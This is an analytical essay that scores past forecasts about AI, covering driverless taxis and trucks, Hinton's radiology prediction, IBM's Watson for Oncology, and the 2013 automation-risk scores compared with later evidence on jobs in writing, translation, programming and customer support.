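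Self-driving taxis were late to use freeways, although freeways look simpler than city streets. Waymo offered freeway rides in late 2025 only to customers who had signed up for them, and in 2026 it stopped using freeways for more than two months. One likely reason is that a taxi that can't handle a situation on a side street can stop and wait for help, which is dangerous at 65 miles an hour. If so, some forecasters were wrong to think the technology would suit long-distance trucking best, since those trucks spend most of their time on freeways and take longer to stop.

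### The delay for each kind of forecast

| Forecast | Kind | Promised for | Outcome | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford: driverless car for ride-hailing | Capability | 2021 | Waymo's service in San Francisco, 2024 | About 3 years |
| Ford: high-volume car without a steering wheel | Deployment | 2021 | Zoox runs such cars on a small scale | At least 5 years |
| Tesla: Los Angeles to New York | Capability | End of 2017 | Missed, then postponed to 2018 | Eight years on, Tesla's taxis still carried a supervisor |
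| Lyft: most rides driverless | Deployment | 2021 | Far short | At least 5 years |
| Transport Forum: 70% of truck-driving jobs could go | Job effect | 2030 | More heavy-truck drivers in 2023 than in 2015 | Not yet due |
| Goldman Sachs: job losses peak | Job effect | Early 2040s | Same | Not yet due |

Scoring Ford's forecast as only three years late on capability is generous, because another company built the car and it still had a steering wheel. That score also counts cars that receive remote help. Brooks's stricter reading excludes them, so by that standard the delay is still growing.

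A rough calculation suggests that Lyft's forecast was ten to thirteen years early. The White House counted about 545,000 taxi and ride-hailing drivers in 2015. If one robotaxi does the work of three drivers, doing half of their work would take about 91,000 cars, or 25 times Waymo's estimated fleet. The fleet would reach that size in 2031 if it doubled every year, or in 2034 if it grew by 50 percent a year, as rides in California have. The forecast was probably even earlier than this suggests, since ride-hailing has grown since 2015.

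Trucks are further behind. In the spring of 2025, Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston with nobody in the driver's seat, but within weeks it put an observer back in the seat at the truck maker's request. One route does not meet the standard in the 2016 survey of AI researchers. The survey's pooled date for truck driving is 2027, which is still to come.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted just over 2 million heavy-truck drivers in May 2023, about a fifth more than in May 2015. The versions of the forecasts that reached the public, which predicted that millions of drivers would be replaced within ten or fifteen years, look badly wrong so far. The economists' own versions allowed for decades, so they do not look wrong. Growth in trucking jobs is also weak evidence of whether driverless trucks would eliminate them, since hardly any such trucks were on the road. FreightWaves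 mentions a worry that the forecasts would discourage people from becoming drivers, but the head of a trucking-school association said at the time that he had no hard evidence of it.

Taxi drivers are hard to track because US statisticians split the old category of taxi drivers and chauffeurs when they revised their list of occupations, and because the employer survey leaves out self-employed people, including most Uber and Lyft drivers. The size of the robotaxi fleet limits how many drivers it could replace. If each car replaced three drivers, 3,600 robotaxis could replace about 11,000 people, or 2 percent of the 545,000 counted in 2015. A change that small would be hard to see in national figures but might show up in local ones, especially around San Francisco, where a third of the cars operate.

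## Scoring the forecasts for radiology and cancer care

In 2016, it was reasonable to expect AI to change radiology sooner than driving. Software that reads medical scans needs only digital images, which hospitals already had, while robotaxi companies have to buy cars and win permits before they can replace drivers. Geoffrey Hinton made the best-known forecast about radiology that year, and the later of his two deadlines passed in November 2026. By then AI could read some kinds of scan at least as well as a radiologist, but American employers were advertising thousands of radiology jobs.

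### What Hinton forecast

Hinton was speaking at a conference called Machine Learning and the Market for Intelligence, according to Data Skeptic, a podcast site. The New Republic quotes him as saying that people should stop training radiologists because "within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists", while allowing that it might take ten. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls that neither of the two AI researchers on stage with Hinton objected. Gans divides the remark into a prediction about technology, which was within Hinton's expertise, and advice about training, which depended on many things outside it.

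Hinton forecast a capability, but he didn't say which task deep learning would do better. He could have meant spotting one disease in one kind of image, reading whatever scans arrive in a working day, or doing the whole job. A commenter in the forum thread *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?* proposed a strict test, that by November 2026 deep learning should be able to replace radiologists completely, apart from legal requirements. Hinton has since said he meant only image analysis, so the fairest standard is probably reading the scans that arrive in an ordinary working day.

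Hinton's advice implies a job-effect forecast that hospitals would not need the people who started training in 2016. An American radiologist trains for ten or eleven years after college, so a student who entered medical school that autumn would finish in 2026 or 2027, close to his later deadline.

### One finding at a time

On the most lenient reading, AI met the first deadline four years early. Mousa, in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, describes CheXNet, a 2017 model that learned from more than 100,000 chest X-rays and detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists. But most such models detect only one thing in one type of image. Their accuracy also tends to fall, by as much as 20 percentage points, outside the hospital that supplied their training data. Developers usually leave blurred images and uncertain diagnoses out of their tests, so the tests are easier than clinical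 practice. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that mistakes surgical staples for bleeding.

In 2021 no system could read the mix of scans that a radiologist sees in a day, so by that standard the five-year forecast was wrong.

### Breast screening

The best evidence for the ten-year deadline comes from breast cancer screening. Outside the United States, two people usually read each mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard method or to screening with AI support. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. Those that scored 10 went to two radiologists and the rest went to one (*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*). The radiologists could also see what the software had flagged.

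Screening with AI found 29 percent more cancers and reduced radiologists' reading by 44 percent, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. The trial mainly tested whether using AI would lead to more interval cancers, which are missed at screening and appear before the next one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial does not establish that AI reduced interval cancers, but it rules out an increase of 20 percent, the limit the researchers had set. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 80.5 percent with AI and 73.8 percent without it, and false alarms were equally common.

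However, a radiologist still read every mammogram. MASAI compared radiologists with and without AI, whereas Hinton's claim was about AI alone.

Kelly, Wilson and colleagues come closer to testing that claim in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026). They ran Google's system on old mammograms from 115,973 British women and checked which of them were found to have cancer within 39 months. The system alone identified 54.1 percent of the cancers, compared with 43.7 percent for the first human reader. Both figures are low because the total includes cancers that nobody found until up to three years later. For every thousand women, the AI would have recalled about ten more than the human reader and caught about two more cancers.

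Kelly and colleagues then installed the system at 12 sites in London in 2023, without letting it affect care. Initially it flagged 11 to 12 percent of women for recall, compared with 4 to 5 percent for the first human readers. The system still told cancers from healthy tissue as well as before, but the team had set its cut-off using images from 2016, and the newer images were different. After an adjustment, it still flagged 7 to 10 percent. A hospital relying on the retrospective result would have recalled far more healthy women than it expected.

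### Difficult cases and whole examinations

Screening involves the same question for every image, so its results are weak evidence about the rest of radiology. A group at Ashoka University in India built a test, *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025), from 50 difficult cases that included CT, MRI and ordinary X-rays. Radiologists got 83 percent right, trainees 45 percent, and the best general-purpose AI model about 30 percent. Two months later, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) reported in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* that Google's new model scored 51 percent.

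The 2026 version has 200 cases and also requires a confidence rating. A confident right answer earns full marks, a confident wrong one loses as many, and "I don't know" scores zero. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, the best of 16 models nearly matched the radiologists on accuracy alone. With confidence included, the radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000 and the best model scored 758. This gap matters in a hospital because a doctor can get help with a case when the software answers "I don't know". Newer models may have narrowed the gap.

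Specialised models are also moving beyond single findings. *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging* (Zhao, Rao and colleagues, 2026) describes Neuro-VL, a model trained on nearly a million brain and other neurological imaging studies. It reads a complete examination, compares it with earlier ones and drafts the report. When the researchers showed it normal scans but asked about a supposed abnormality in a particular place, it avoided inventing a serious disease 97 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. But the study compared Neuro-VL with other AI models and used radiologists' reports as the answer key, so it can't show whether Neuro-VL is better than a radiologist.

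Harrison.ai, which makes radiology software, tested its own model on a mock version of part of the British specialist exam. The model scored 86.5, above the pass mark of 73.2, according to *Domain beats generalist where it counts*. Passing places the model among qualified radiologists, not ahead of them.

I would score the ten-year forecast as not met, though fairly close. AI seems to be at least as good as a single radiologist at finding cancer on screening mammograms. For the usual mix of scans, these studies don't establish that any single system does better than a radiologist, and on difficult cases radiologists were still better than AI at judging when they might be wrong.

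### Over a thousand products

By the end of 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised 1,451 AI medical devices, of which 1,104 were for radiology, according to RT Medical's *Radiology Maintains Dominant Position in Medical AI*. The count is a better measure of how many companies entered the market than of how well their products work. Nearly all AI devices took the FDA's streamlined route, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*, and makers of assistive tools on that route mainly have to match a product already on sale. AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* reports that only 0.3 percent of the radiology tools have a registered prospective trial.

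Hospitals vary widely in how much they use these tools. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk* reports that roughly half of US radiologists use AI in some capacity. HealthExec's *Despite AI, burnout continues to dog radiologists* describes an international survey in which 57 percent of radiologists said they did not use it routinely. By contrast, the Mayo Clinic has more than 250 models, and Antonopoulos describes a network of 20 centres where 91 percent of radiologists have used AI tools and reports on trauma X-rays took a third less time.

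Payment may explain much of this variation. Imaging Technology News' *MedScout Releases '27 Radiology Market Outlook* (2026) describes a market report that found that reimbursement determines which tools spread. An earlier generation of software followed the same pattern. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, began paying extra for computer-aided mammogram reading in 2001, and by 2010 about 74 percent of American mammograms were read with it. Mousa describes a study in which clinics that adopted the software did 20 percent more biopsies but found no more cancer. Medicare ended the extra payment in 2018. Scoring a mammography forecast in 2010 by use alone would have counted the software as a success, even though it did not help.

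### More radiologists, and better paid

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*, cites an economist's estimate that the number of active US radiologists grew by about 10 percent in ten years. That is about the same as the growth in US employment overall. The Mayo Clinic's radiology staff grew much faster, from around 260 radiologists in 2016 to more than 400, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*, but growth at one famous hospital is weak evidence of a national trend.

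Pay and vacancies show the demand more clearly. The average radiologist earned $571,000 in 2025, 9 percent more than a year earlier. Mousa gives an earlier average of $520,000, up 48 percent from 2015, while consumer prices had risen by about a third. In May 2026, 7,469 radiologist jobs were advertised, and 1,470 of them had been open for more than 60 days. Caseloads rose by 25 percent between 2018 and early 2025.

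The number of radiologists lags behind demand because training takes years and places are limited. American residency programmes, which train doctors as specialists, offered a record 1,208 radiology places in 2025, but this was only 4 percent more than the year before.

The advice to stop training radiologists was therefore wrong by both deadlines. The radiology trainee who wrote the New Republic article knows at least a few people who chose other careers because of such predictions. But radiology remains one of the most competitive specialties to enter, so the advice probably had little effect on the number of radiologists.

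### Why AI didn't reduce the need for radiologists

Hinton says he misjudged the radiologist's job. In Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), he explains that he based his idea of a radiologist on a former student who disliked dealing with people and spent all his time interpreting scans. In a 2012 study of three hospitals, radiologists spent only 36 percent of their time reading images and the rest on other work, such as supervising examinations, advising other doctors and teaching.

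As a rough calculation, suppose AI halves the time spent reading scans, which is 36 percent of the work, and the other 64 percent takes as long per scan as before. The work per scan falls to 0.18 + 0.64 = 0.82 of its former level. If the number of scans then rises by 25 percent, total work is 0.82 × 1.25, or about 1.03 times its former level, so hospitals need slightly more radiologists than before.

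But the result depends heavily on the 36 percent. A reader of Mousa's article objected that many radiologists now work remotely and do little except read, so Hinton's former student may be less unusual than he used to be. For radiologists who spend 90 percent of the day reading, the same calculation gives (0.45 + 0.10) × 1.25 = 0.69, or nearly a third fewer jobs.

The number of scans rose partly because Americans got older and more of them had health insurance. Faster reading can also increase demand. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, radiologists at one Vancouver hospital became nearly twice as productive on CT scans. Over roughly the same period, imaging per insured American patient rose by 60 percent, and no radiologists lost their jobs because of the change. Hinton now gives this elastic demand as the first reason his prediction failed.

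Payment and liability rules are also based on a doctor being involved. Medicare and Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. Malpractice insurers often exclude diagnoses that software makes alone, because one faulty program could harm thousands of patients. Exceptions are narrow. IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes, can work without a doctor, but only for adults not already diagnosed with such damage and only if the photographs are good enough. Its maker also accepts liability for its errors.

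Finally, the tools cover only part of what radiologists look for. About 60 percent of the models address stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, but these conditions account for a minority of American scans. This is the reason most likely to disappear soon, since models such as Neuro-VL already interpret whole examinations.

Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, thinks AI could already replace "a great deal of radiologists". If he is right, the main reason it hasn't is that rules require a radiologist to sign each report. But hospitals also want more radiologists than before, which has more to do with the number of scans than with the rules.

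### Early or wrong?

Hinton has revised the forecast several times.

| When | What he said | Date it implies |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Deep learning will do better than radiologists | 2021, or perhaps 2026 |
| 2023 | It will match them in another 10 or 15 years | 2033 to 2038 |
| May 2025 | AI and people will interpret most images together | No exact year |
| July 2025 | The 2016 forecast was wrong "by about a factor of three" | About 2031 |
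| June 2026 | AI will eventually read nearly all scans | None |

Hinton's correction appeared in the New York Times in May 2025. He said he had spoken too broadly and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. Two months later, in a conversation summarised in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), he partly blamed the medical profession's conservatism for the delay. By June 2026 he was calling the forecast "a bad prediction" and saying he had been "way early".

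Some evidence supports calling Hinton's forecast "early". Knowable Magazine credits him with foreseeing that radiologists would work alongside software that matches or exceeds their performance. He was right to pick out radiology, which accounts for about three-quarters of all authorised medical AI devices. In about a year, AI also went from scoring far below trainees to nearly matching specialists on the Indian group's tests of difficult cases, which makes his 2031 date look plausible for reading scans.

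The dates were part of Hinton's forecast. A student choosing a specialty in 2016 needed to know whether the change would come in five years or twenty, and Hinton's answer was wrong. The latest version of his forecast has no deadline and is about who reads the scans, so it is a deployment forecast. When asked in 2026 whether there would be fewer radiologists in future, Hinton said he didn't know.

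### Watson for Oncology

IBM's promises about cancer treatment failed more completely. After its Watson computer won the quiz show Jeopardy! in 2011, IBM worked with Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York, on a product called Watson for Oncology. It was meant to recommend treatments based on a patient's details, medical literature and the hospital's expertise. In 2013 the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston announced a separate Watson project as part of a campaign to end cancer. The Wall Street Journal reported in January 2014 that IBM's chief executive, Ginni Rometty, hoped Watson as a whole would earn $10 billion a year within a decade. This was in effect a deployment forecast, since the money would have to come from hospitals and other customers using Watson.

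MD Anderson shelved its project in 2016 after spending about $62 million, according to auditors at the University of Texas. Watson for Oncology did reach hospitals, many of them in Asia, with mixed results. Doctors at Manipal hospital in Bangalore found that its advice was consistent with their panel's decisions in 93 percent of 638 breast cancer cases. At a South Korean hospital, the figure for colon cancer was about half. Agreement is an odd measure of success, because doctors learn little from it, and disagreements can't be resolved without following the patients.

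In 2018 the health news site STAT reported on internal IBM documents that described the program's "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations. Doctors had trained it on a small number of invented cases instead of real patients' records. In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell much of its Watson Health business to an investment firm, two years before the end of the decade covered by Rometty's forecast.

Watson for Oncology had a harder task than software that reads mammograms. Researchers can eventually check a mammogram reading against whether the woman develops cancer. But no one can observe how a patient would have done on a treatment she didn't receive, so Watson lacked the large set of correct answers that Frey and Osborne had thought software needed to learn from.

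In 2013, Frey and Osborne's "The Future of Employment" cited Watson's work at Memorial Sloan Kettering as a sign that computers were entering diagnosis, but it gave physicians and surgeons an automation-risk score of 0.0042, among the lowest of its 702 occupations. The score covers every kind of doctor, so it doesn't separate radiologists from family doctors. Hinton reached the opposite conclusion about medicine within three years, partly because he was thinking of a single task, while Frey and Osborne were rating whole jobs.

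## Scoring the work that was rated safe

Frey and Osborne rated writers and artists almost as safe from automation as doctors. Writers and authors scored 0.038, application developers 0.042, fine artists and illustrators 0.042, and graphic designers 0.082. Interpreters and translators (0.38), computer programmers (0.48) and customer service representatives (0.55) had middling scores. By late 2026 AI could do a large part of the work in all seven occupations. The effect on jobs has been much more uneven. In the United States, the clearest losses are in the three occupations with middling scores.

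### Why creative work looked safe

Frey and Osborne thought creative work was safe because nobody could specify for a machine what makes a new work good. Their example was making a subtle joke, for which a machine would need knowledge as rich as a person's and some way to measure subtlety. Creative values also differ between cultures and change over time. They thought it unlikely that machines would take over highly creative occupations "in the next decades".

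Engineers got round this problem when they built language models and image generators. They trained the models on enormous collections of human work and then adjusted them using people's judgments of the results, without writing down what makes a paragraph or a picture good.

The 2013 scores rated some writing jobs as safe and others as at risk. Editors got 0.055, but proofreaders got 0.84 and technical writers 0.89, so the model separated writing that needs originality from writing to a specification. It was less consistent about software. Frey and Osborne expected algorithms to eventually write programs better than humans, much as automatically optimised compilers had outperformed hand-written ones. Their classifier still gave application developers 0.042, because its inputs covered only the dexterity, originality and social skill a job required, and included nothing about databases of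 code.

### Newer measures reverse much of the order

Since 2018, researchers have built many measures of how exposed occupations are to AI. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) introduced the most widely used one, which rates tasks by whether access to a language model could at least halve the time they take. A task scores 1 if the model alone is enough, 0.5 if it needs extra software built around the model, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's score is the average over its tasks. If the model alone could halve the time for four of ten tasks, and two more would need extra software, the score is (4 + 2 × 0.5) / 10 = 0.5.

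The table shows the five occupations that *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) lists as most exposed on this measure, along with each occupation's 2013 score.

| Occupation | Exposure to language models | 2013 automation-risk score |
|---|---|---|
| Survey researchers | 0.84 | 0.23 |
| Interpreters and translators | 0.82 | 0.38 |
| Public relations specialists | 0.81 | 0.18 |
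| Writers and authors | 0.79 | 0.038 |
| Animal scientists | 0.78 | 0.061 |

None of the five was in the high-risk group in 2013. The 2013 scores also tend to be higher for lower-paid occupations (a correlation of −0.56 with wages), while the newer scores tend to be higher for better-paid ones (+0.42).

The extent of the reversal depends on the measure. *Towards the Terminator Economy* (2024), which also used language models to rate jobs, found a negative correlation with the 2013 scores and attributed it to the earlier scores' focus on robots and routine tasks. *Exposure of occupations to technologies of the fourth industrial revolution* (2021) found no overall correlation between the 2013 scores and a 2018 measure of how well machine learning suits each job. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) reports a positive correlation of 0.29 between the 2013 scores and its own.

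A measure that changes as AI improves helps to locate the reversal. Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, split about 19,000 work tasks into 99,157 smaller ones and had three language models rate each of them at four stages of AI: before generative AI, chatbots, reasoning models, and agents that carry out work by themselves. Each task gets three ratings from 0 to 100. A is the share of time AI could save, B is the share of the task it could complete without a person, and C is the share on which people keep an advantage, for instance because the work needs physical presence or legal authority. Exposure is then

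E = (A + B + (100 − C)) / 3

Average exposure across all occupations rose from about 12 at the first stage to 45 at the fourth. The ten occupations whose exposure rose least all involve physical work, such as roofing, dishwashing and housekeeping, and all had 2013 scores above 0.5. The ten that rose most had more varied 2013 scores. Application developers and database administrators scored very low, while technical writers and medical transcriptionists scored 0.89. The newer measures therefore mostly match Frey and Osborne's scores for routine work with text, but manual work now looks much safer and original work done on a computer looks more exposed.

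The level of any exposure score deserves little trust. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which three newer models applied the 2023 rubric and produced average exposures that differed by a factor of 3.6. The ranking of occupations is more stable, since the three models that Dominski and colleagues used ordered them almost identically.

Exposure is a fairly good guide to who uses AI. Across 141 occupations, the rise in Dominski and colleagues' score correlates at 0.71 with the share of workers who say they use generative AI at work. That share is 81 percent for programmers, 79 percent for software developers and 11 percent for housekeepers. Exposure to pre-chatbot machine learning has no correlation with use.

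However, exposure ratings do not show whether an occupation will lose jobs, and they hardly distinguish between AI helping workers and replacing them. According to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026), ratings of exposure and of outright automation correlate at about 0.94 across tasks. Finding out what happened to workers requires data on the workers themselves.

### Writing and illustration

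Even the chatbots of 2023 made ordinary writing much faster. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues describe an experiment in which people writing reports and delicate emails finished about 40 percent sooner with AI, and another in which law students saved 22 percent of their time on legal drafting. Across several fields, AI tended to improve individual creative work but make different people's work more alike. This suggests that Frey and Osborne's worry about creative values was partly justified.

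AI agents can now also complete many whole freelance projects. The Remote Labor Index measures how often their work on real projects is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 percent when the index appeared in October 2025. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported 41.3 percent.

Freelance websites are the best place to look for an early effect on demand, because clients there buy one piece of work at a time and can stop at any time. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) summarises several studies of these sites. Demirci and colleagues found that postings for writing and coding fell by 21 percent relative to postings for more manual work, and that postings for image creation fell by 17 percent. Hui and colleagues found that artists lost work and earnings after image generators arrived. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues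 estimated that demand for skills such as writing and translation fell by 20 to 50 percent.

Being good at the job gave little protection. *From Producing to Validating* (2026) cites research in which experienced, top-rated freelancers did no better than the rest, and may have done worse. This is evidence against the natural defense of the 2013 scores, that AI takes only low-quality work.

Freelancers have adopted AI tools that clients could use instead of hiring them. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) reports interviews with 30 freelancers in Bangladesh. Ten of the eleven in design and media used AI. One of them, Mostafizur Rahman, said that a logo used to take three to five days and that AI can now make one in at most 15 minutes. The interviews show how someone can gain from AI while losing customers to it, but thirty interviews cannot show how common this is.

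All this evidence probably overstates the damage to writers and illustrators as a whole. A chatbot can more easily fill a small order for product descriptions than replace a magazine's staff writer, who also finds stories, checks facts and works with editors.

### Translation

Machines have taken on the most work in translation, but people remain in the occupation. *AI抢走翻译员“饭碗”？* (樊, 2026) reports figures for China from an industry survey presented by Peng Tianyang, who heads a translation school in Beijing. Companies deliver nearly 30 percent of translation tasks with no human translator, and about 40 percent as machine output edited by a person. Among professional translators, 99.1 percent work with AI. Yet the occupation has about 6.9 million people and is still growing by 0.9 percent a year. The industry's output shrank in 2025, although that figure excludes technology companies that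 sell AI translation.

Pay can fall even when headcount is stable. *AI翻译冲击下，翻译行业从业者面临生存困境与转型抉择* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅, presents the accounts of four Chinese translators. Rates for written translation, once 350 to 500 yuan per thousand characters, are now commonly 150 to 200, though the comparison is somewhat unfair because the older figure was for high-end work. At the top of the market, one company owner who specialises in medicine can charge up to 8,000 yuan for a day's interpreting, more than twice the 2017 rate. Newcomers are worst off. The cheap, simple jobs they used to learn on now pay too little to live on or have gone to machines, and clients with difficult work want translators with years of experience.

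The United States had fewer interpreters and translators in 2024 than in 2019, and those who remain may also have worse jobs. In *Interpreters Are Suffering Worse Working Conditions as Employers Integrate AI* (Thompson, 2026), staff at LanguageLine, a large interpreting company, described heavier workloads, erratic schedules and burnout. Employment counts and risk scores would not measure that change.

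### Programming

Programming is the clearest case of AI gaining a capability earlier than the scores implied. AI can now rewrite very large programs with little supervision, and around four in five programmers and developers use it at work.

American employment has since shrunk among programmers and grown among developers. Even allowing for changed job titles, the 2013 scores deserve some credit for separating the two. The difference in employment can't be due to what AI can do, because Dominski and colleagues find that exposure rose by almost the same amount for both.

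Experience matters too. A study by Teutloff and colleagues, which *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* also summarises, found that in work that complements AI, such as machine-learning programming, demand rose for skilled freelancers and fell for novices. Translators describe a similar split.

### The Stanford payroll study

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on beginners. The three Stanford economists first published it in August 2025 and updated it a year later. They used records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. Their main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and contains 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month. They matched job titles to occupations, sorted the occupations into five equal groups by Eloundou and colleagues' exposure scores, and tracked employment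 by age from November 2022, the month ChatGPT appeared.

Total employment in the sample grew by about 6 percent, and by about 4 percent in the most exposed group, so there was no general loss of jobs. The picture is different for workers aged 22 to 25. Their employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. The shortfall is therefore

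1 − 0.89 / 1.10 = 0.19

Employment of young workers in exposed jobs is 19 percent lower than it would be if it had kept pace with employment of young workers in less exposed jobs. The shortfall was 15 percent in the data for July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

The 19 percent figure is the gap between young workers' employment in more exposed and less exposed occupations, not the share who lost their jobs. About half of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations. A graduate who takes a hospital job instead of one in customer support lowers employment in the more exposed group and raises it in the less exposed group, so that person is counted twice in the gap. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only about 2 percent.

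Firms reduced their number of young workers by hiring fewer of them. Departures fell in exposed and unexposed jobs alike, and base pay hardly diverged between the two groups, though the records leave out bonuses and shares. Anthropic publishes data on whether users of its Claude models hand over a task entirely or work through it with the model. Employment of young workers fell in occupations where handing over tasks is common, but not where people mostly work with the AI.

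### What else could explain the gap

Critics have offered several other causes. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘It’s not going away’*, reports that economists at Google blamed rising interest rates, while others pointed to overhiring by technology firms, remote work and the after-effects of the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested many of these explanations by comparing occupations that were alike on the factor in question. The table shows the growth gap between the most exposed and least exposed fifths of occupations for workers aged 22 to 25, in a sample of firms that goes back to 2018.

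| Adjustment | Gap in employment growth, percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | −17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9.1 |
| All three | −8.0 |

By this measure, interest rates explain almost none of the gap, though the measure may capture construction and factories better than offices. Construction is very sensitive to interest rates and hardly exposed to AI, so higher rates should have narrowed the gap. Leaving out technology firms or computer occupations also makes little difference.

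Education is a more serious rival explanation. Adjusting for it halves the gap, and after all three adjustments the remaining gap could be due to chance. This is hard to interpret because exposed jobs are mostly graduate jobs. The adjustment removes a distortion if the pandemic damaged graduates' skills, but it removes part of the effect being studied if AI is replacing the kind of knowledge that colleges teach. A similar gap among jobs that employ few graduates favours the second interpretation, but does not settle the question.

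Timing is the other difficulty. Frank, Sabet and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* that the decline began too early for chatbots to have started it. Exposed occupations did boom during the pandemic and were already falling back in 2022. The Stanford team calculates that young workers' employment in the most exposed jobs, relative to the least exposed, rose about 13 points above its 2018–19 level and has since dropped by about 30. The first 13 points of that drop reversed the boom, but the other 17 came after November 2022 and are harder to explain as a return to normal.

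The payroll sample may also not represent the country, since it contains few very small firms and too many exposed jobs. Between 2022 and 2024 the gap was 13.2 points in the payroll data but 2.2 points in the Census Bureau's large annual survey, where it could be zero. The two sources match closely for professional, information and financial services and differ mainly for education, health and government. Records from the Nordic countries show little effect on young workers.

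Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. "Whatever it is," Brynjolfsson told Lichtenberg, "it's not going away." AI seems likely to be part of the cause, since the decline tracks how people use it, but the 19 percent is closer to an upper bound on its effect on young workers in exposed jobs than to a best estimate.

### Customer support and the national survey

Dominski and colleagues looked for the same pattern in the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate. They compared the first half of 2026 with the first half of 2023 to see whether employment had changed more in occupations whose exposure had risen more. Overall, they found no significant loss of jobs. But the number of workers under 30 fell by about 8 percent for each 12-point rise in exposure, which is roughly the difference in exposure between an average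 office job and an average computer job. Unemployment among these young workers did not rise, which again suggests that fewer entered these occupations. The researchers found no such pattern in the years before generative AI.

In their results, the decline is concentrated among young workers without a college degree, contrary to the usual account of which young people are affected. Customer service representatives account for about a quarter of the estimated decline, arts and media jobs for 11 percent, and computer and mathematical jobs for only 2 percent. College graduates aged 30 to 49 gained jobs in the same exposed occupations.

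Customer support has the strongest evidence of harm to beginners, and Frey and Osborne were bolder about it in their text than in their score. They mentioned a company whose speech software answered calls for 60 to 80 percent less than an outsourced call centre. But they scored the job at 0.55, which put it in the medium-risk group, below roofers and dishwashers. AI may not be responsible for the whole decline in these jobs, because firms also move this work abroad and were using software to answer customers before chatbots.

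These estimates are less certain than their precision suggests. Comparisons that end in 2025 show a decline of 3 to 5 percent for workers under 30, so the 8 percent figure depends on two quarters of data. An earlier version of the study, which Lund and colleagues cite, reported a fall in overall employment in exposed jobs. That fall does not appear in the new version, which has better scores and more data.

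### Was "safe" right?

The table brings together the scores and the outcomes. The American job figures are for all ages.

| Work | 2013 score | Use of AI at work | Jobs or demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 0.038 | Common among freelancers | Freelance demand for writing and translation down 20 to 50% |
| Illustration and design | 0.042 to 0.082 | 10 of 11 Bangladeshi freelancers in design and media | Freelance postings for images down 17% |
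| Application development | 0.042 | 79% of US software developers | US jobs for developers and testers up by a third, 2019–25 |
| Translation | 0.38 | 99.1% of Chinese professionals | US jobs down 9%, 2019–24 |
| Programming | 0.48 | 81% of US programmers | US jobs down 54%, 2019–25 |
| Customer support | 0.55 | 44% in a related group of US office jobs | US jobs down 7%, 2019–24 |

How well the scores did as a capability forecast depends on what counts as automatable. The Oxford workshop counted a job as automatable only if a machine could do every task in it. By that standard, AI has probably not automated any of the four safe occupations, and the Brier score is 0.003, which is nearly perfect. If AI only has to be able to do a large part of the work, all four count as automatable and the Brier score is 0.90, close to the worst possible. The looser standard better matches what most readers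 took from the study, and it also tests the reasoning behind the scores. Frey and Osborne thought the creative part of these jobs would resist machines, and AI now does much of that part.

The "safe" rating was wrong as a forecast of AI deployment. Frey and Osborne offered their scores as a rough timeline, which put housekeepers, at 0.69, long before application developers. Developers are now about seven times as likely as housekeepers to use AI at work.

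The job-effect forecast has done best. American employment fell in the three occupations with middling scores and grew strongly among developers. Freelance writers and illustrators are the main exception. Few people in any occupation report losing a job to AI. About 3 percent did in a poll of 1,250 employed Americans described in Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026), while 6 percent said they had moved into a role that AI created. But the poll covered only people with jobs, so it missed anyone who had lost a job and not found another, or had never been hired.

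The verdict on jobs should stay provisional because of that last group. An occupation that stops hiring beginners shrinks slowly, because most of its existing workers stay. If 3 percent of its workers left each year and nobody replaced them, it would be only 9 percent smaller after three years and 26 percent smaller after ten.

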